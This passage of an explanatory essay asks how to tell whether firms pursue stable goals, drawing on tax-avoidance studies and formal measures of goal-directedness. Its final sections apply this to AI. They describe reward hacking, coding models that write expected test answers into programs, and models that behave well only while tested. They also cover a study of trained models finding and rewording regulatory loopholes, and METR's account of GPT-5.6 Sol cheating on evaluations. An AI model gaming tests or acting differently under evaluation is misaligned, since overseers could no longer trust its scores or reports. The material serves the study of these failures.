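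*D* × *x* − *c* × *x*² − *F*,

and it is largest when *x* = *D* / (2*c*). Suppose splitting shipments has no fixed cost and a *c* of 100, which the lower limit raises to 200. Using a zone has a *c* of only 62.5, but the importer must first spend 20 to set up there or find a partner.

| | Splitting shipments, old limit | Splitting shipments, new limit | Export processing zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importer owing 100 | evades 50%, gains 25 | evades 25%, gains 12.5 | evades 80%, gains 20 |
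| Importer owing 50 | evades 25%, gains 6.25 | evades 12.5%, gains 3.1 | evades 40%, loses 10 |

The larger importer splits shipments at first. When this becomes harder, it pays the fixed cost of the zone and evades more than before, because each additional dollar is cheaper to evade. The smaller importer can't recover the fixed cost, so it keeps splitting shipments and evades less. Stricter enforcement can therefore increase evasion among large firms while reducing it among small ones.

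Yang estimates that the lower limit cost the government $36.8 million between December 1990 and February 1992, a net loss of $11.4 million in duties and $25.4 million in added inspection fees. The fee estimate is more reliable than the duty estimate. Total use of the three methods he tracked (shipments of $500 to $5,000, shipments under $500 and the zones) rose by about 1 point, with a margin of error from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 3.5. The data are therefore consistent with either complete displacement or a moderate fall in avoidance.

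Some of the shift may also have been legal. An exporter that had been splitting shipments could have moved its factory into a zone, where it was entitled to import materials duty-free. That would be a real response, since the factory moved, but it would look the same as smuggling in the shipping records.

### Where closing a route raised revenue

Import inspections did raise revenue in many other countries. In *Integrity for Hire*, Yang (2008) examined inspection programs around the world between 1980 and 2000 and found that revenue from import duties rose by 15 to 30 percent in the first five years, a gain of 2.6 times the programs' cost. Revenue from other taxes did not change noticeably, which suggests that the gain did not come from other financial reforms made at the same time. The result also held when he compared only years in which a country had the same leader, finance minister and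 head of customs.

The difference probably comes from the share of imports each program covered. Yang points out that the Philippines inspected less than half of its imports in the period he studied. Other countries for which figures exist usually required inspections for 80 to 90 percent, so importers had fewer ways to avoid them. The Philippines extended its program to nearly all imports in March 1992.

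*Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption*, by Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga, estimates that inspections reduced fraud in the Philippines, increased it in Argentina and had no significant effect in Indonesia. The Philippine result may be compatible with Yang's, since inspections could have reduced fraud overall even if lowering the limit in 1990 did not.

A US rule for individual taxpayers had a larger effect. When the IRS began requiring a Social Security number for each dependent on a tax return, claims fell by 7 million, and most of the claims that disappeared had been fraudulent, according to earlier work that Slemrod and colleagues cite. A taxpayer who had invented a child could not easily supply a number for it. The number of claims doesn't show whether some of these taxpayers then overstated other deductions, but most employees have few deductions they could inflate by as much.

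## Which responses show that a firm pursues a stable objective

Companies in Ecuador that had to report more revenue also reported almost as much in additional costs, which suggests that they were aiming for a particular result and had more than one way to reach it. Most studies observe only one response to one rule, and a small model shows why little can be inferred from that about how much a firm cares about its tax bill.

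### What one response cannot show

Suppose a firm pays tax at rate *t* on its reported profit, which it can lower by cutting the taxed activity or by relabeling. After the firm has cut its activity by *x*, removing another dollar of reported profit costs *x* / *b*, and after it has relabeled *m*, removing another dollar costs *m* / *k*. A larger *b* or *k* therefore makes that method cheaper. The firm uses both until the next dollar costs as much to remove as it saves in tax, so it cuts activity by *t* × *b* and relabels *t* × *k*.

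At a tax rate of 25 percent, a firm with *b* = 80 and *k* = 20 cuts activity by 20 and relabels 5, while a firm with *b* = 20 and *k* = 80 cuts activity by 5 and relabels 20. Both report 25 less profit. The second firm may relabel more because it has a better accountant or faces a vaguer statute, but it is no more determined to avoid tax.

Let *w* be the weight that whoever runs the firm puts on a dollar of tax relative to a dollar of any other cost. An owner who resents taxes might have a weight above 1, and a salaried manager who gets no share of the savings might have one below 1. The firm then cuts activity by *w* × *t* × *b* and relabels *w* × *t* × *k*.

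| Firm | *w* | *b* | *k* | Cut in activity | Amount relabeled | Fall in reported profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible factory | 1 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Well-advised factory | 1 | 20 | 80 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Half-hearted factory | 0.5 | 160 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 25 |

The flexible factory and the half-hearted one behave identically, although one cares half as much about tax as the other. Even a researcher who could split the fall in profit perfectly into real and relabeled parts would not see the difference, because the ratio of the two parts is *k* / *b*, which depends on relative costs and not on how much the firm cares about tax. Another tax change would not help, since *w* always appears multiplied by *b* or *k*. At a rate of 40 percent, for example, both factories cut activity by 32 and relabel 8.

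The cost of relabeling the last dollar would distinguish the two factories. The flexible one continues until relabeling the next dollar costs 25 cents, while the half-hearted one stops at 12.5 cents. An adviser's invoice might show this cost, but a tax return does not.

The model also complicates the test of blocking one method and watching whether the firm switches to another. If the government makes relabeling impossible, the flexible factory's reported profit is 20 lower than before the tax instead of 25, and the well-advised factory's is only 5 lower. Neither cuts its activity further, because each had already cut it to the point where further cuts would cost more than they saved in tax. The well-advised factory had no other cheap method, so it looks as if it has given up trying to lower its tax. Firms do switch if the methods affect each other's cost, if a new method has a fixed cost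 that was not worth paying before (as in Yang's model of Philippine importers), or if the owner wants to report a particular profit. A switch to a new method is therefore informative, but the absence of one has many possible explanations.

### Preferences behind a real response

In Slemrod's general model, the real response depends on the ease of avoidance as well as on preferences, so real responses alone may not reveal preferences. Slemrod and Yitzhaki do call it natural to presume that a response such as labor supply depends only on preferences, whereas governments can change how much people avoid and evade.

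Earning more can make avoidance cheaper. A plumber with a large turnover may find it easier to hide a given sum than one with a small turnover. If the tax rate is *t* and the cost of avoidance falls by *g* for each extra dollar of true income, the effective tax rate on extra work is *t* − *g*. With a tax rate of 25 percent and a *g* of 10 cents, the plumber decides how much to work as if the rate were 15 percent. Slemrod calls *g* the "avoidance-facilitating effect".

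In the extreme case from the first section, the cost of avoidance depends only on reported income. Suppose the owner of a small firm earns 100 and reports 60, pays 15 in tax and 5 to an adviser, and keeps 80. If she earns 110 and still reports 60, she pays the same tax and fee and keeps 90. She keeps all of the extra 10, so the tax can change how much she works only by making her poorer. An owner who would readily trade work for leisure would therefore appear as unresponsive as one who would not.

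This case is unrealistic because hiding 50 usually costs more than hiding 40, but some version of the problem is likely wherever avoidance is easy. The notices in Ecuador and the lower inspection limit in the Philippines are useful because they visibly changed the cost of avoidance.

### Formal definitions of having a goal

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to state more exactly when behavior justifies talk of a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", in which an observer predicts what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett's standard is whether this treatment is useful. It isn't useful to say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, because that doesn't explain why the stone falls along a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. The thermostat is a borderline case, since the rule "if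 the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature".

For many firms, an outsider who sees only one line of the accounts can't tell whether the firm is pursuing an objective or following a fixed rule. "It always books office costs under production" is as short a description as "it wants to pay less tax", and predicts that line equally well. The wish to pay less tax is the better description only when it also predicts the firm's other choices, such as the timing of its invoices and its legal form.

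Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a probability. They describe a system either as a device, by a rule that gives an output for each input, or as an agent, by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. They then work out how likely the observed behavior would be under each description, averaging over all the rules and all the goals they consider. If *D* is the likelihood for devices and *G* the likelihood for agents, and the two are equally probable at the start, then

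P(agent | behavior) = *G* / (*G* + *D*).

They tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing four colored balloons. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent description was about 940 times as likely as the device description. When it turned at every wall, the device description was much more likely, although a person watching might say that it wanted to avoid walls. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions. So did one that changed goals halfway, as long as the model allowed for rare changes of goal. By this standard, a firm that makes mistakes on its tax return, or changes its aim when a new owner arrives, can still count as pursuing a goal.

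Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water optimally, but nobody would say that it is trying to. Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent under this definition.

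The condition that the firm finds out matters because a firm can't respond to a tax change it doesn't know about, whatever its objective. Kenton and colleagues also distinguish a goal from a means by cutting the link between them. Suppose the government abolished the profit tax but still required returns. If the firm then stopped holding down its reported profit, low reported profit had only been a means to something else, most likely more money after tax. A firm can therefore have a very stable objective, net income, without any lasting interest in the methods researchers observe.

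MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a number instead of a yes or no. They measure how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. When a system chooses among *n* options, and *u*(*d*) is how well option *d* serves the goal, an imperfect optimizer picks *d* with probability

*π*(*d* | *β*) = exp(*β* × *u*(*d*)) / Σ exp(*β* × *u*(*d*′)),

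where the sum runs over all the options and *β* stands for competence. At *β* = 0 the choice is random, and a very large *β* means that the system almost always picks the best option. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses whichever *β* fits best:

MEG = max over *β* of E[Σ (log *π*(*D* | *β*) − log(1 / *n*))].

*D* is the option the system takes, the sum runs over its decisions, and E is the average over its behavior. Their example is a mouse that can go toward some cheese or away from it, but the arithmetic is the same for a firm choosing between two lawful labels, one of which lowers its tax. If the firm picks the lower-tax label 80 percent of the time, the best-fitting optimizer does too, and the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If it always picks the lower-tax label, the score is 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two options. A firm that chose by tossing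 a coin would score 0. One that always picked the higher-tax label would also score 0.69, because the score measures how far behavior is from chance in either direction.

MacDermott and colleagues placed a simulated agent on a small grid and enlarged its target from one square to four. The agent behaved optimally each time, but its score for reaching the target fell, since a larger target is easier to hit without aiming. Similarly, a firm that hits a target exactly gives better evidence of aiming for it than one that only moves in the right direction. Chinese firms that reported research spending of exactly 3 percent of sales, or companies in Ecuador that amended their revenue to match the tax authority's figure exactly, are unlikely to have done so by accident. But a growing firm's deductions could easily rise without the firm thinking about tax.

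Computing MEG requires trying out different behavior in the same environment, which economists can do in a model but rarely with real firms. The score also depends on what the observer measures. Any predictable system gets the highest score for aiming at its own actions, so a researcher who recorded only firms' labels could conclude that firms care about labels.

### Whether a goal is a fact about the firm

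Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because the same behavior can fit both a broad goal and a more specific one. A tennis player may want to win the match, or to win it by a certain margin, and the same shots fit both descriptions. Similarly, the costs that companies in Ecuador added could have served a wish to pay little tax, to report a normal profit margin or to avoid an audit.

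Another reason is that other agents respond. A firm chooses labels partly by guessing what tax inspectors will check, and inspectors choose what to check partly by looking at the labels. Each side's best move therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

Looking inside a system may not reveal which objective it pursues. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then used classifiers to try to identify each network's task from its internal weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This shows only that these classifiers failed on raw weights, but it illustrates the broader point that different internal arrangements can serve the same goal.

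Orseau and colleagues would accept much of this. They present the probability of agency as dependent on the observer's initial view of which rules and goals are plausible. They also note that, if the observer starts with one very general view of devices, the influence of that view fades as the record of behavior grows.

Competing descriptions of a firm's goal often predict different behavior. Suppose Ecuador's tax authority announced that it would no longer use profit margins to choose whom to audit. A company that wanted to pay little tax would report an even lower margin, while one whose accountant simply aimed for last year's margin would carry on as before. The company's response would rule out one of these descriptions, though it would not settle every question about what the company wants.

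Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. Their objection is convincing against any single score meant to hold for every observer. It is weaker against a prediction that a particular company will find another way to report less profit when the tax authority closes one, because observers with different ideas about goals can all check whether the company does so.

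### The cases compared

In the cases studied here, three observations help show whether a firm pursues a stable objective. The first is whether its response varies with what it stands to gain, as Kenton and colleagues' definition requires. The second is whether the response shifts to another route when one closes. The third is whether an independent record shows the change, which helps establish what kind of response it was.

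| Case | Does the response track the stakes? | Does it move when a route closes? | Does it survive an independent measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US top incomes, 1986 and 1993 | Yes, income followed the lower rate across tax forms and years | Not tested | Mostly not: high earners reported no extra hours of work |
| Kansas business income | Yes, the increase came from people with wages to relabel | Not tested | No sign of more sales or investment |
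| US equipment write-offs | Yes, investment rose more where the write-off was worth more | Not tested | Yes, census surveys show more equipment and workers |
| Chinese research threshold | Yes, each size group clustered at its own threshold | Partly: large foreign firms clustered after losing their old low rates | Partly: other administrative expenses fell at the threshold |
| French firms at 49 employees | Yes, underreporting rose where the duties began | Not tested | No, the cluster vanishes in payroll records |
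| US managerial titles | Yes, the titles multiplied at the overtime threshold | Not tested | No separate record of duties |
| Ecuador's notices | Unclear: large gaps drew no more replies than small ones | Yes, companies that added revenue also added costs | Revenue yes, added costs mostly impossible to check |
| Philippine import inspections | Yes, goods with higher tariffs moved more | Yes, to smaller shipments and then to export zones | Customs records confirm the movement but not its legality |

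Nearly every response varies with how much the firm stands to gain or lose, which rules out pure habit in most cases. A habit formed before a rule existed would not produce a cluster at the rule's threshold. But this doesn't show that firms would have kept looking for other ways to gain after losing one. In most cases, researchers couldn't observe that because they had only one rule change to study.

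The Ecuadorian study gives the most direct evidence of switching because it tracked the same companies across different lines of their tax returns. The Philippine figures cover groups of products, so some of the growth in the export zones may have come from importers that had never split a shipment. In that case, total avoidance held up without any single firm switching methods. The Chinese firms lost their old rates in a reform that also changed many other things.

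Both answers in the equipment row are yes, but the question remains open because a firm that cared only about having good machines at a low price would have responded the same way.

### Cheap labels and costly changes

Relabeling arguably reveals more about a firm's objective than a real response does, because relabeling usually serves only to lower tax, whereas a firm may buy a machine to produce goods. Suppose half of all firms are intent on low tax. Of these, 60 percent relabel a certain cost, while 10 percent of the others do so through error or habit. A firm that relabels is then six times as likely to be intent on low tax as not. Suppose also that, when write-offs become more generous, 60 percent of the tax-minded firms buy a machine, and so do 50 percent of the others. A firm that buys one is only 1.2 times as likely to be intent on low tax as not.

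Relabeling takes little money or effort, so it is weak evidence of how strongly a firm wants the result. In the earlier model, even a firm with a weight of 0.1 on its tax bill would relabel if it only had to change some paperwork. A costly change shows that the motive is at least strong enough to outweigh the cost. If a French firm really stayed at 49 employees by turning away an order worth €50,000 in profit, its manager preferred losing that money to taking on the legal duties that start at 50 employees.

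Costly changes are also limited as evidence because they may have nothing to do with tax in particular. The owner in the first section stopped making 25 units because the tax rise left her with 0.4 less on each. Her decision is good evidence that she weighs her earnings against her own time and savings, but she would have made the same decision, for the same reason, if her materials had cost more.

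Relabeling is therefore better evidence of a firm's goal, while costly changes better show how strongly the firm holds it. Spending that serves no other purpose would show both, for example if a Chinese company spent 7 million yuan on pointless research to reach the threshold, or a Philippine importer paid to set up in an export zone only to avoid duty. Researchers can rarely establish that the spending had no other purpose, but they can more easily observe a firm trying a second method after the first fails. If 40 percent of the tax-minded firms in the example would then find another label, compared with 4 percent of the others, seeing a firm do so would raise the odds that it is tax-minded from 6 to 1 to 60 to 1, provided that the same bookkeeping habit doesn't explain both labels.

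### Refunds that firms leave unclaimed

Zwick (2021), in *The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity*, found that most eligible US corporations did not collect tax refunds the government owed them, as firms that consistently pursued low tax would. Between 1998 and 2011, a corporation that made a loss could set it against profits from earlier years and get an immediate refund, or save it to deduct from later profits. At a tax rate of 35 percent, a corporation that had earned 150 over the previous two years and then lost 100 could claim 35 at once. If it saved the loss and had no profit to set it against for two years, the deduction would be worth 30.6 at the time of the loss, using a 7 percent discount rate.

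Zwick examined more than 1.2 million cases in which a corporation was eligible for a refund of at least $1,000. Corporations claimed the refund in only 37 percent of these cases, collecting $187 billion of the $357 billion available. If all these choices are treated as those of a single decision maker facing the same stakes each time, the MEG score is about 0.03 out of 0.69, and it would indicate a goal of leaving refunds unclaimed rather than collecting them.

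Using the profits that firms went on to earn, Zwick calculated that the refund was worth more than waiting in 79 percent of cases. Firms that did not claim had on average used only about half of their loss after two years and three quarters after six, partly because many never became profitable again. Filing costs also don't explain why so many firms did not claim. Zwick puts these costs at roughly $40 to $3,000 for most firms, compared with a median refund of about $5,700, and small and medium-sized firms left around half of the refunds above $10,000 unclaimed.

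Many firms that did not claim the refund seem not to have made a decision about it. Only 30 percent of non-claimers had ticked the box on their return to give it up. In the following year, 38 percent of non-claimers had not added the loss to their stock of unused losses, so they may have lost track of it.

This evidence counts against the idea that the typical firm searches systematically for ways to pay less tax, but it doesn't show that firms are indifferent to tax. On Kenton and colleagues' definition, a firm that would have claimed the refund if it had known about it still aims to pay less tax. Some firms may also have held back out of caution, because a claim leads the tax authority to review the firm's earlier returns. The authority isn't allowed to use the review to collect more than the refund, but many managers may not know that or may not want the attention. A firm that had understated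 its profit in those years would have had a particularly good reason not to claim, and giving up the refund might have helped it keep its tax low.

Ignorance and filing costs do not explain Zwick's results for the largest firms very well. The share of worthwhile refunds left unclaimed fell from 65 percent among the smallest firms to 25 percent around the ninetieth percentile of size, then rose to 43 percent among the largest. Large companies know the rules, so Zwick examines how the refund interacted with other taxes and audits. Among the largest firms, those paying the alternative minimum tax, a parallel calculation that limits deductions, were 20 percentage points less likely to claim the refund.

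Most of the other studies measure the response of the firms that reacted, such as the minority of notified companies in Ecuador that amended their returns. There is reasonable evidence that some firms pursue low tax by several means, but little sign of a stable tax objective among the large majority that ignored the notice, missed the refund or never applied for the lower rate.

### The firm, its managers and its advisers

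In 2011, 96 percent of US corporations paid an outside preparer to complete their income tax return. If a firm's response depends on which preparer it uses, the objective behind that response may not be the firm's.

Zwick tested whether tax preparers affect refund claims, using about 62,000 firms that changed preparers between two years in which they were eligible for a refund. A certified public accountant was 6.8 percentage points more likely to claim the refund than a preparer with no professional license. Preparers with larger clients were also more likely to claim. A firm might hire a better preparer just when it gets a better manager, so Zwick also looked at firms whose preparer had died or moved away, and found similar effects. Preparers made no difference among the largest firms, which tend to hire the most sophisticated preparers or have their own tax departments.

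Licensing explains little of the low take-up, since only about 9 percent of the firms that switched had an unlicensed preparer. Replacing all the unlicensed preparers with accountants would raise claims by less than one percentage point.

A preparer's interests also differ from the client's. US rules generally prohibit preparers from charging a share of the tax they save, so most charge by the hour or by the form. They gain little from a refund and may have to answer awkward questions if it leads to an audit. British agents who filed claims for research tax relief in return for a share of the money had the opposite incentive, and some of their clients may not have particularly wanted to avoid tax.

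Zwick cites research finding that individual managers influence their companies' effective tax rates, and that many chief financial officers use theoretically incorrect tax rates when they make decisions. If a company's tax payments change when an executive leaves but its business stays the same, the executive was probably responsible for the difference.

Whether a system appears to pursue an objective can depend on how an observer divides it into parts. Kenton and colleagues give an example from machine learning in which one component, the critic, is optimized only to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, only to choose whatever the critic rates highest. Neither aims at the reward on its own, but together they steer toward it. A company can work the same way. Its adviser wants to recommend positions that will survive an audit, and its manager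 signs whatever the adviser recommends. The company pays little tax year after year, although neither is particularly intent on that.

If an owner pays a manager in shares, their interests largely coincide, and it may be impossible to tell whose objective the company is pursuing. Kenton and colleagues' procedure fails here because it treats two agents with the same payoff as one. This hardly matters for predicting what the company will do until their interests diverge, for example when the manager sells the shares.

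Whether a firm appears to pursue a stable objective also depends on the period an observer considers. If a heater began to cool rooms, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, but its designers would build the next one differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as part of an agent only when they include the process that created it. A bookkeeper who follows a written procedure is much like the thermostat. Her entries may not change in the year after a new tax, but over ten years the owner may rewrite the procedure, replace the bookkeeper or hire a different adviser.

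## Reading evasive behavior in AI systems

An owner who rewrites a bookkeeper's procedure changes what the firm reports, whatever the bookkeeper wants. Training changes an AI system's behavior in a similar way. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, a program or another model gives each a score, called the reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward hacking means scoring well in training or testing without doing the intended task. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, compare the problem to drafting laws, since people who stand to gain will work hard to obey a law's wording while defeating its purpose.

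### Three ways to pass a test

Suppose a company asks a coding model to repair a program that miscalculates invoices, and accepts the repair if the program passes 20 tests. The model can fix the calculation, which is like a real response. Or it can write the 20 expected answers into the program, so that the tests pass but most other invoices are still wrong. This is like relabeling, because the program now counts as repaired although its calculation is still faulty.

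The analogy to timing shifts is looser. A model might fix the calculation when a request looks like a test and take the shortcut when it looks like ordinary work. Like an executive who collects her pay in a low-tax year, it would be choosing when to do something based on when it benefits most. But the executive still reports her income in some year, whereas the model never makes up the careful work it skips after the test.

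| What the model does | Tests passed | Customers' invoices after a repair made under test | Customers' invoices after a repair made in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task | 20 of 20 | Nearly all right | Nearly all right |
| Behaves well only while tested | 20 of 20 | Nearly all right | Mostly wrong |
| Passes the check without doing the task | 20 of 20 | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong |

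Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, use a similar pair of coding models to argue that a score can't show which strategy produced it. They would examine the models' edits, since a string of special cases suggests a shortcut, and vary the conditions to see whether the behavior changes. They argue that these tests would be needed even with a well-designed reward, because good behavior in training doesn't show how the model gets its score or what it will do in conditions that training never covered.

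The comparison with firms fails in one important respect, because a firm's aim is easier to identify than a model's. A dollar of tax saved is worth about a dollar to the owner whatever else she wants, so economists start with a plausible aim, even if they disagree about how much weight she gives it. Training may have rewarded a model for passing tests, following instructions and pleasing the people who rated its answers, and nobody knows in advance which of these aims it will carry into a new situation. A model that writes in the 20 expected answers may be pursuing a high score, but it may also have misread the request, copied a habit from its training examples, or failed to find the real fault.

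AI researchers have one advantage over economists studying firms, because they can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point and change a single sentence of its instructions.

### Loopholes in simulated regulations

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated settings with rules like those that firms face, in areas such as finance, health care and immigration, and trained models in them. For 32 of the settings, they took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed loopholes in them. Another 20 were invented settings with a planted loophole, and the last 20 retold the invented ones in fictional worlds.

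In each round of training, the model read the rules, its role, the scoring system and a list of loopholes already closed, then wrote several plans in ordinary prose. A second model translated each plan into actions from a fixed list, worked out the consequences and scored the plan. The first model never saw the list of actions or the mechanics of the simulation, so it could not search through combinations of actions.

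A plan that broke the rules on closed loopholes earned nothing. A permitted plan earned 0.5, or 1 if it beat the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank within the group. A plan that set a record and ranked first earned about 2. After each round, the researchers added a rule against each successful loophole.

In a setting based on airline tickets, the model earned points for getting a traveler to the destination cheaply. It was never told to look for loopholes, but its plan included "hidden-city" ticketing, in which the traveler buys a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and gets off at the connection. This is relabeling in the ordinary sense, because the airline sells the same journey under another destination. The plan matched nine of the ten amendments in that setting.

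The researchers measured recall, the share of the real or planted loopholes that the model found, and precision, the share of its plans that matched one. They compared training with three methods that leave the model unchanged and use the same number of attempts.

| Method | Loopholes found, real regulations | Plans matching a known loophole, real regulations | Loopholes found, invented settings | Loopholes found, fictional worlds |
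|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many plans in one pass | 54% | 84% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting with the list of closed loopholes | 43% | 79% | 46% | 51% |
| Combining and mutating earlier plans | 53% | 79% | 52% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 91% | 52% | 52% |

On the real regulations, the model trained with reinforcement learning had the highest recall, 61.25 percent, and the highest precision, 90.85 percent. Four other models trained the same way found between 46 and 52 percent of the loopholes. Asking the untrained model for many plans found 54 percent, and in the fictional worlds this method did better than training. Training improved the search for real loopholes, but much of the knowledge was already in the model.

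The models had probably memorized some of the loopholes they found. The researchers collected the real loopholes from news reports, forums and policy documents, the kind of text that language models learn from. In a setting based on US drug patents, the trained model first found the loophole that Congress closed in 2003, then the one that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013, and then some that bills still before Congress would close. Liu and colleagues present this as a replay of the reform's history, but the order could equally reflect how often people have written about each loophole. The invented settings are better evidence of whether models can discover loopholes. Training gave no advantage there, except that a model trained on the real regulations beat models trained directly on the invented and fictional ones by more than 15 percentage points in the best case.

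The researchers also tried to discourage the behavior by multiplying the penalties in the scoring system by up to 20. This delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model eventually found. A penalty discourages only the conduct it covers, and a plan that stays within the rules may never trigger one. Changes to the training method did little better. In three settings, the most effective change lowered recall from 0.70 to 0.57 by making the model's plans less varied.

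Asking the trained model to review its own plans did not help much either, since it flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes as exploitative. Models often refused when the researchers asked them directly for loopholes, but almost never when asked to maximize a score.

In five settings, the researchers extended training from 10 to 100 rounds. The best scores came early, but the model kept finding loopholes as the list of closed ones grew. Later plans often used the same mechanism, reworded to comply with the new rule, much as companies in Ecuador reported higher costs when they had to report more revenue. However, this persistence is a property of the whole training process and not necessarily of the model, because the researchers rewarded higher scores in every round and altered the model to get them. When they only showed an unaltered model the growing list, it found 43 percent of the loopholes,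 fewer than with any other method. The result is strong evidence that rewarding a score keeps producing ways around the rules, but much weaker evidence that the trained model has a goal of its own.

It is also debatable whether all of this is hacking. The airline setting rewarded cheap travel, not respect for the airline's pricing, so a model that found a cheap ticket did what the researchers had scored, much like an accountant who lawfully reduces a client's tax. The failure is clearer if, like Liu and colleagues, one treats the regulation's purpose as the intended task.

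Liu and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The simulation simplifies how institutions work, and a language model judged whether plans matched known loopholes, although it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 pairs. The study tested only a few defenses and did not include closed frontier models or systems that use tools. The researchers describe their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measure of economic damage.

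### Why fixing one measure moves the problem

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. They start from the observation that when developers fix one kind of gaming, they find another along a dimension nobody was monitoring. Their model adapts a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers with several duties neglect the ones their employer can't measure.

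An AI system has a limited amount of effort, such as computation, to divide among several qualities of its work. The designer values quality *i* at *w*ᵢ. The evaluation covers only some qualities and gives each of them a weight *r*ᵢ. The system behaves as if the weight on a quality were

*λr*ᵢ + (1 − *λ*)*w*ᵢ if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − *λ*)*w*ᵢ if it doesn't.

Here *λ* is between 0 and 1 and measures how far behavior follows the evaluation instead of what the designer wants. Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation, so a system with a high *λ* behaves well only while tested.

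Suppose the coding model has 90 units of effort to divide among passing tests, writing readable code and handling unusual inputs safely. The company gives each of the three a weight of 1, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. With *λ* at 0.5 and evaluation weights of 1, the model divides its effort as follows.

| | Passing tests | Readable code | Unusual inputs | Total value to the company |
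|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company would choose | 30 | 30 | 30 | 16.4 |
| Evaluation covers tests only | 60 | 15 | 15 | 15.5 |
| Evaluation covers tests and readability | 40 | 40 | 10 | 15.8 |

When the company starts scoring readability, the code becomes more readable but handles unusual inputs less well, because effort shifts away from the only quality still unscored. The company is better off overall, since its loss falls from about 6 to 4 percent of the ideal value. Improving a measure can therefore be worthwhile even when it worsens what the measure still misses.

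Wang and Huang's assumptions don't imply their further claim that the system puts too little effort into a measured quality if the evaluation gives it less weight than the designer does. The effort a quality gets depends on how its weight compares with the others. If the tests in the second row had a weight of 0.8, the model would still spend about 56 units on them, far above the ideal 30, because the other two qualities would count for even less.

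They also argue that the problem grows when AI systems use tools, because each pair of tools that interact can go wrong in its own way. If a fifth of all pairs interact, a system with 10 tools has at least 19 qualities to check and one with 100 tools has at least 1,090. A developer who can run one and a half checks per tool covers 15 of the 19 and 150 of the 1,090. This assumes that each check covers only one quality, but a test of the finished work may catch many bad interactions at once, so coverage need not fall as quickly as the formula implies.

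The theory explains neglect better than deception. It fits a busy employee who never tidies a filing cabinet that nobody inspects as well as it fits a model that writes false answers into a program. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable systems would go further and degrade the evaluation itself, but they offer only a partial formal analysis of that step.

### One model, three time horizons

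Anyone who reports a test score has to decide whether to count a pass achieved without doing the work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, faced this decision in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. It tests models on software tasks and defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task prohibits. On its standard setup, METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had evaluated.

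Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 6 properly, cheats on 8 and fails 6. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent if the evaluator throws out the eight tasks. The model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is therefore longer than these tasks if cheating counts as success and shorter if it counts as failure. METR found the same kind of spread.

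| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the highest at nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years, because excluding the cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

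Each rule measures something different. Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model does the work as specified, but it may understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Similarly, a Chinese firm that relabels office costs as research may be able to do more research than it does. Counting cheating as success shows how often the model gets a result that the test accepts. Leaving out the tasks where the model cheated works only if they are like the rest, and they probably aren't, because a model has more reason to cheat on tasks it finds hard.

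METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. It also notes that the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post under a confidentiality agreement, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

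### Shutdown and unclear instructions

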